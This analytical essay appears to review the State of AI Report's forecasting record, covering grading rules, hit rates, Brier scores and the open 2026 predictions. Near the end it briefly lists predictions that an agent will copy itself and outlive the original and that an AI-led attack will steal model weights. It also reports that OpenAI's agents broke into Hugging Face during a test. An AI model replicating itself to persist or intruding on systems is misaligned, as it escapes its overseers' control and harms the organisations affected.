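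There was a better argument for grading the prediction partially correct. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The audio reportedly came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. State and federal authorities investigated, but they pursued the political consultant behind the calls and the phone companies that carried them. The prediction was right about the misuse and the investigations, but wrong about the target.

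The 2025 prediction about data centers had much more evidence behind it when the authors graded it. Benaich cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data center, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. He reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. In Georgia, candidates for governor and attorney general faced questions in October debates about their connections to data center projects.

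But the prediction also required the opposition to sway some of the November elections, and a list of winners alone wouldn't show that. Confirming it would require evidence that a candidate won or lost because of data centers, perhaps from comparing results near proposed sites with results elsewhere, or from exit polls in a close race. Critics of data centers had already won primaries, which is some evidence of influence, but many other factors could explain those wins.

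The State of AI Report could avoid this problem by leaving such predictions open until the next edition. Its scorecard already has a category for them, and grading a prediction a year late is better than grading it before the event.

### Predictions that were simply wrong

The State of AI Report has published post-mortems of two failed predictions from its 2024 list. The first was that investment in humanoid robots would "trail off" as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

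State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes much of this to one company, Figure. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a $39 billion valuation, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. But it had also raised $675 million in 2024. Even without Figure, the total rises from about $0.7 billion to a little under $2 billion, so the prediction would have failed anyway.

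The State of AI Report says its prediction assumed investors would wait for evidence of demand, but they were betting that better AI models would eventually make general-purpose robots possible. It calls this underestimating "narrative gravity". A product can have few customers for years while its makers raise money easily. The report adds that its doubts about the product "may still prove directionally right", but that would not make the prediction correct, because it was about investment.

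State of AI Report's second post-mortem, *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, covers the prediction that strong results from Apple's research would speed up on-device AI, which runs on a phone or laptop instead of in a data center. It says on-device AI did gain momentum, but from small open models and better chips across the industry. Apple delayed its new version of Siri until 2026, and in January of that year it agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power Siri. The forecasters had read Apple's papers and assumed that good products would follow.

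The State of AI Report describes its prediction about Apple and on-device AI as "right trend, wrong protagonist". Its rules allow a partial when the right trend comes through the wrong actor, so this could have been a partial. A miss is the better grade, because without Apple the prediction is only that on-device AI would make progress, which hardly anyone doubted. Even the trend is less clear than the report suggests. The same post-mortem concludes that the intelligence people wanted from an assistant still needed very large models, and Apple uses data centers to run the one it rents from Google.

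### Does being early count?

On a generous count, nine of the 23 misses have since come true or nearly so: the five in the table, the drug, Anthropic's rise, OpenAI's change of governance and the money for defense start-ups. That is a substantial share, but it isn't good evidence that the authors could see what was coming. Most events that are possible in one year become likely over many. Suppose that something has a 20% chance of happening in any given year:

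- Within 1 year: 20%
- Within 3 years: 1 − 0.8³ = 49%
- Within 5 years: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%
- Within 10 years: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Someone who made a lot of predictions like this would miss four out of five in the first year. After five years, two thirds would have come true, and the forecaster could say that the misses were mostly a matter of timing. Waiting can only improve the score, because a miss can become a late hit but nobody rechecks whether the hits still look right. Investment in most booming industries eventually falls, and if investment in humanoids falls in 2029, even that prediction could be called early.

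Dates are also hard to predict when the event seems inevitable. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, DeepLearning.AI's review of the 2025 edition, said the edition's predictions "mostly seem like matters of course" and gave as an example the prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. A year later, the State of AI Report found no retailer that had reported this and graded the prediction a miss. It may well happen eventually, but a retailer deciding what to build for the next holiday season needed to know whether it would happen that year.

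The authors mostly accept this, writing on the accuracy page that a one-year limit should punish early predictions because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". "Timing" is therefore a fair description of some of their misses, and it becomes an excuse only if readers give them credit for it. If the authors are mainly unsure of the date, they could give probabilities for two dates. For example, a 10% chance of a billion-dollar training run by October 2024 and a 60% chance by the end of 2026 would have been a claim about timing that readers could check.

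## What the hit rate says about forecasting skill

About half of the State of AI Report's predictions have been right. The report argues on its accuracy page that this record shouldn't be compared to coin flips, because most of its predictions are about events that rarely happen. If so, getting half of them right is impressive. Readers can't check this from the lists of predictions alone, because the lists don't include how likely each event was.

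### Calibration and the Brier score

One common measure of skill for forecasters who state probabilities is calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the events occur. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

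The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that someone gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't:

- First event: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Second event: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
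- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Somebody who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

Nobody can calculate either measure for the State of AI Report, because its predictions don't include probabilities. Very different forecasters could have produced the same 33 hits out of 69. The table gives three possibilities and counts partials as events that didn't happen.

| What the authors might have believed | Brier score | Verdict on the forecaster |
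|---|---|---|
| Every prediction was 50% likely | 0.25 | Well calibrated, but unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones |
| Every prediction was 90% likely | 0.43 | Badly overconfident |
| The eventual hits were 80% likely and the rest 20% | 0.04 | Excellent |

In his website summary for language models, Benaich lists "partial-credit calibration" as a feature of the predictions index. But giving half credit for partially correct predictions produces another hit rate, not a measure of calibration.

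The hit rate is still a useful starting point for reading the next list. Without other information, a reader could give each new prediction about a 48% chance of being graded a hit, or a 38% chance of meeting the stricter recount's standard for one.

### How much 69 predictions can show

If the 69 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 48% hit rate would run from about 36% to 59%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because some predictions fail together. For example, two of the four misses on the 2021 list, about ASML's value and takeovers of chip start-ups, depended on the market for chip companies.

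Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many predictions, which at nine or ten a year means waiting more than twenty years. Small samples are also a problem for forecasters who do state probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of an AI forecaster against prediction markets. The researchers said that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the two statistically.

The problem is much worse for individual topics. In July 2026 the State of AI Report concluded that it was better at predicting technology companies than dealmakers and governments. With half credit for partly correct predictions, its industry predictions had scored 75% and its research predictions 63%, compared with 38% each for geopolitics and investment.

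But those last two topics had only four predictions each, and one hit out of four is compatible with a true hit rate of about 5% to 70%. Seven of the ten industry predictions were hits, which is compatible with 40% to 89%, so the ranges overlap a lot. The six policy predictions had a 67% hit rate, higher than the research predictions, so there is little evidence of a particular weakness at predicting governments.

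The hit rate for each category also depends on how predictions are labeled. The State of AI Report classifies its prediction about chips and the US-China trade war as hardware. Classifying it as geopolitics would raise the hardware rate from 44% to 50% and lower the geopolitics rate from 38% to 30%. Adding the two media predictions from the 2025 list, a miss and a partial, lowers the media rate from 67% to 50%.

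The 2025 list had two hits out of ten, down from a 53% hit rate on the earlier lists, but the drop could be chance. If every prediction had a 53% chance of being a hit, a list of ten would produce two hits or fewer about 4% of the time. There are eight lists, and the chance that at least one would do this badly is roughly one in four. The 2025 predictions may also have been harder, since several had two conditions.

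The 2026 list won't settle the matter. At a 48% hit rate, anything from two to seven hits out of nine would be unremarkable.

### How hard were the predictions?

The State of AI Report describes most of its predictions as "low base-rate events", meaning events of a kind that seldom happens in a given year. It says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

One way to test this is to separate predictions of change from status-quo predictions (that something won't happen or will stay as it is). Only five of the 69 are clearly status-quo predictions.

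| Status-quo prediction | List | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning continues to dominate, with no major alternative | 2018 | Partial |
| No self-driving company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | 2019 | Hit |
| NVIDIA doesn't complete its purchase of Arm | 2020 | Hit |
| Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | 2023 | Hit |
| Challengers make no meaningful dent in NVIDIA's market position | 2024 | Hit |

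These scored well, with four hits and no misses, but there are too few of them to inflate the overall hit rate much. The other 64 predictions produced 29 hits, a rate of 45%.

Some predictions that the status quo would hold were very safe. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019, less than a tenth of the threshold in one such prediction. It also drove in other states, so the real margin was smaller.

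The Arm prediction could be easy or hard, depending on how a grader reads it. Predicting that NVIDIA's takeover would eventually collapse was bold, because most announced takeovers go through. Predicting only that it wouldn't finish within a year was much safer, because deals that need approval from regulators in several countries often take longer than that. Only the safer version had come true when the State of AI Report graded the prediction a hit in October 2021, citing the missed deadline and the ongoing regulatory investigations. The bolder version came true four months later, when the deal collapsed in February 2022.

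Predictions of change can also be easy to get right, especially when many organizations could make them come true. The 2019 list predicted that a Fortune 2000 company outside the five biggest technology firms would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning, so nearly 2,000 companies could have made it correct. Other hits required only that a Chinese lab make a significant breakthrough, that universities create AI degrees, or that a Hollywood-grade production use generative AI for visual effects.

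Other hits were harder to predict. In October 2024, few people would have thought it likely that an open model would beat o1 within a year, or that a conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI system. Some predictions therefore had low base rates, but the claim that most did is doubtful.

How good the record looks depends on how likely the predictions were to come true. If their average chance was 20%, someone choosing such predictions at random would expect about 14 hits out of 69, and the report's 33 would be remarkable. If the average was 45%, they would expect about 31, which is close to the actual number.

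### Three weeks ahead

The State of AI Report says its best prediction, judged by its consequences, was probably the 2020 one that neural networks using attention would spread from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer work out which parts of its input are relevant to each other. The report emphasizes that it made this prediction "before Vision Transformers published".

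The 2020 prediction about transformers in computer vision came out on 1 October, only three weeks before Google's researchers posted their Vision Transformer paper on 22 October, so they must have done nearly all the work already. Facebook researchers had also used a transformer to detect objects in images that May, so the prediction described a change that was already under way.

The prediction still deserves credit, because convolutional networks led in image recognition when it was made and Vision Transformers ranked first on ImageNet a year later. But it was more a good reading of current research than a forecast of something distant, and it shows how a one-year prediction can succeed without much foresight.

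### When the obvious doesn't happen

How obvious a prediction seemed at the time can be a poor guide to how difficult it was. DeepLearning.AI's review, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, gave three of the 2025 predictions, about shopping agents, an AI-made film and data centers, as examples of "matters of course". One was a miss and the other two were partials.

The reviewer was right about the general trends, but the specific result that each prediction required didn't happen, or hadn't happened by the grading date. People seem to judge whether a prediction is obvious by the trend, while the grade depends on the details. The low score is therefore some evidence that the 2025 list was harder than it looked, though it could also mean that the authors set their thresholds badly.

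### Forecasters who give numbers

The AI Digest survey for 2025 shows what could be learned if the State of AI Report stated probabilities for its predictions. In the survey, 421 people, most of them fairly junior and expecting rapid progress, forecast test scores, company revenue and public opinion for the end of the year. They could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The table leaves out one test, OSWorld, whose tasks changed during the year.

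| Question | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
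| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

If the forecasters were well calibrated, 80% of their ranges would have contained the result. About 76% did across these six questions, which is close, but the forecasters were clearly overconfident about revenue. There are also only six results to judge by, however many people forecast them.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose:

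- Cybersecurity: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
- Autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
- Weapons: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- Brier score: 0.26

A scorecard would show two hits and one miss, a respectable hit rate of 67%. But the Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% every time, because the forecasters were only mildly confident when they were right and fairly confident when they were wrong. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the example shows that a hit rate leaves out how confident the forecasters were.

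The survey can also rank its participants, because they all answered the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that comparing people on the same questions is the only real way to measure forecasting skill, because even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. People also need to forecast at about the same time. Some participants entered the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model and had seen the model's scores. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, placed 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who forecast before the announcement.

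### Other self-graded lists

Comparing the State of AI Report with other lists that lack probabilities is much less informative. Rob Toews, a partner at the venture firm Radical Ventures, also publishes ten AI predictions a year and grades them himself. He counted five right and five wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025). This matches the strict hit rate of the State of AI Report's 2023 and 2024 lists, but the two forecasters were predicting different things.

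Toews doesn't use partial grades, and he graded at least one prediction more strictly than the State of AI Report's rules would require. He predicted that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five US cities. They did so in three, and reached 8% and 6% in two others. He graded the prediction as wrong, but it would be a partial under the State of AI Report's definition. Some of his other predictions were easier to satisfy, such as his prediction of "major progress" toward AI that builds better AI.

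In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%, a far higher score than Benaich's. He says he was right, for example, that language models would still be unreliable and that few AI companies would be making a profit. Predictions that existing problems will continue are usually safer than predictions of something new, so 94% doesn't make him twice as good a forecaster as Benaich. His "high confidence" label does at least give readers a rough idea of how sure he was.

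Lists of events also hide underestimates of the speed of change. Most of the State of AI Report's misses were events that didn't happen within the predicted year, which makes its authors look too optimistic about that speed. But forecasters who gave numbers often underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had already passed $100 billion by July.

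A list of predicted events can't easily show that kind of error. If AI companies' revenue grows five times as fast as expected, the scorecard shows the error only if the State of AI Report made a prediction about revenue. The humanoid robot prediction is a rare case where the report predicted a decline and growth followed instead.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use a method that can show errors in both directions. They compared actual progress with the dates in their scenario and estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The State of AI Report could do the same for its numerical predictions, such as those about ASML's value or the cost of a training run.

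### Borrowing probabilities from a market

Prediction markets could supply some of the missing probabilities. Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* let people bet on each of the ten predictions. Prices from before the grading would show how likely traders thought each one was, and therefore which hits were surprising.

Because the market was set to "strictly abide" by the State of AI Report's verdicts, traders were betting on how Benaich would grade a prediction, which isn't quite the same as whether it would come true. A trader who correctly thought that no new app would meet the conditions would have lost money when Benaich accepted Formula Bot. Manifold's markets on Toews's 2026 list work the same way. In *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, traders put a 63% chance on Toews grading that prediction correct.

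The State of AI Report's reader vote would be more useful if it asked for probabilities. If every reader thinks a prediction is 60% likely to come true, they may all vote yes, and the result would look like certainty.

### The nine open predictions

Most of the 2026 list is easy enough to check. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) rates how hard each prediction would be to grade from public information. The table also lists what a grader would need.

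| Prediction | Lee's rating | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard sets a rule on liability for AI agents' purchases | Easy | The published rule |
| A US regulator or exchange links an abnormal stock move to retail investors' AI agents | Easy | An official statement |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents | Easy | The law |
| US AI labs launch frontier cyberdefense products | Easy | Launches after 8 October 2026 |
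| An AI-led attack steals a closed frontier model's complete weights | Medium | Disclosure of the theft |
| A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and outlives the original | Medium | Disclosure of the incident |
| An agent halves its failure rate after a month of customer work | Hard | A fair test before and after |
| An autonomous AI team beats human-led model research | Hard | An agreed measure of success |
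| AGI 2027 | Impossible | A definition |

Even a prediction that is easy to check can be hard to grade by the October deadline. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly plunged, regulators took almost five months to publish their report. If AI agents cause a similar crash in the summer of 2027, an official explanation may come too late to count.

The two predictions that Lee rates hard could also be too easy to satisfy. Any company could publish a case study in which its agent's failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, and any lab could choose a research problem that suits its AI team. The grades will depend on how much independent evidence Benaich asks for.

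The last prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, and Lee notes that the State of AI Report's only explanation is that progress is very fast. One possible standard is the definition used by LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. According to Lee, LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. "AGI 2027" is a very bold prediction by that standard, but much less bold if a company's announcement that it has built AGI is enough.

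Lee defends the omission, suggesting that leaving out a definition may be more honest because choosing one largely decides the answer. But that is a reason to choose the definition before the result is known. Otherwise, Benaich will have to pick one in October 2027, when he can see which verdict each definition would produce. He will also be grading almost three months before the year ends.

The cyberdefense prediction has the opposite problem, because it may already have been true. In October 2025, almost a year before the prediction, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an AI agent that finds security flaws in software and suggests fixes. Aardvark started as a private beta, so it might not count as an official launch. Benaich also describes a need that commercial models didn't meet. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, safeguards on those models blocked Hugging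 Face's requests for help with the investigation, and it had to use a Chinese open model. A hit should therefore require a product that launched after the prediction and that defenders can use in such an emergency.
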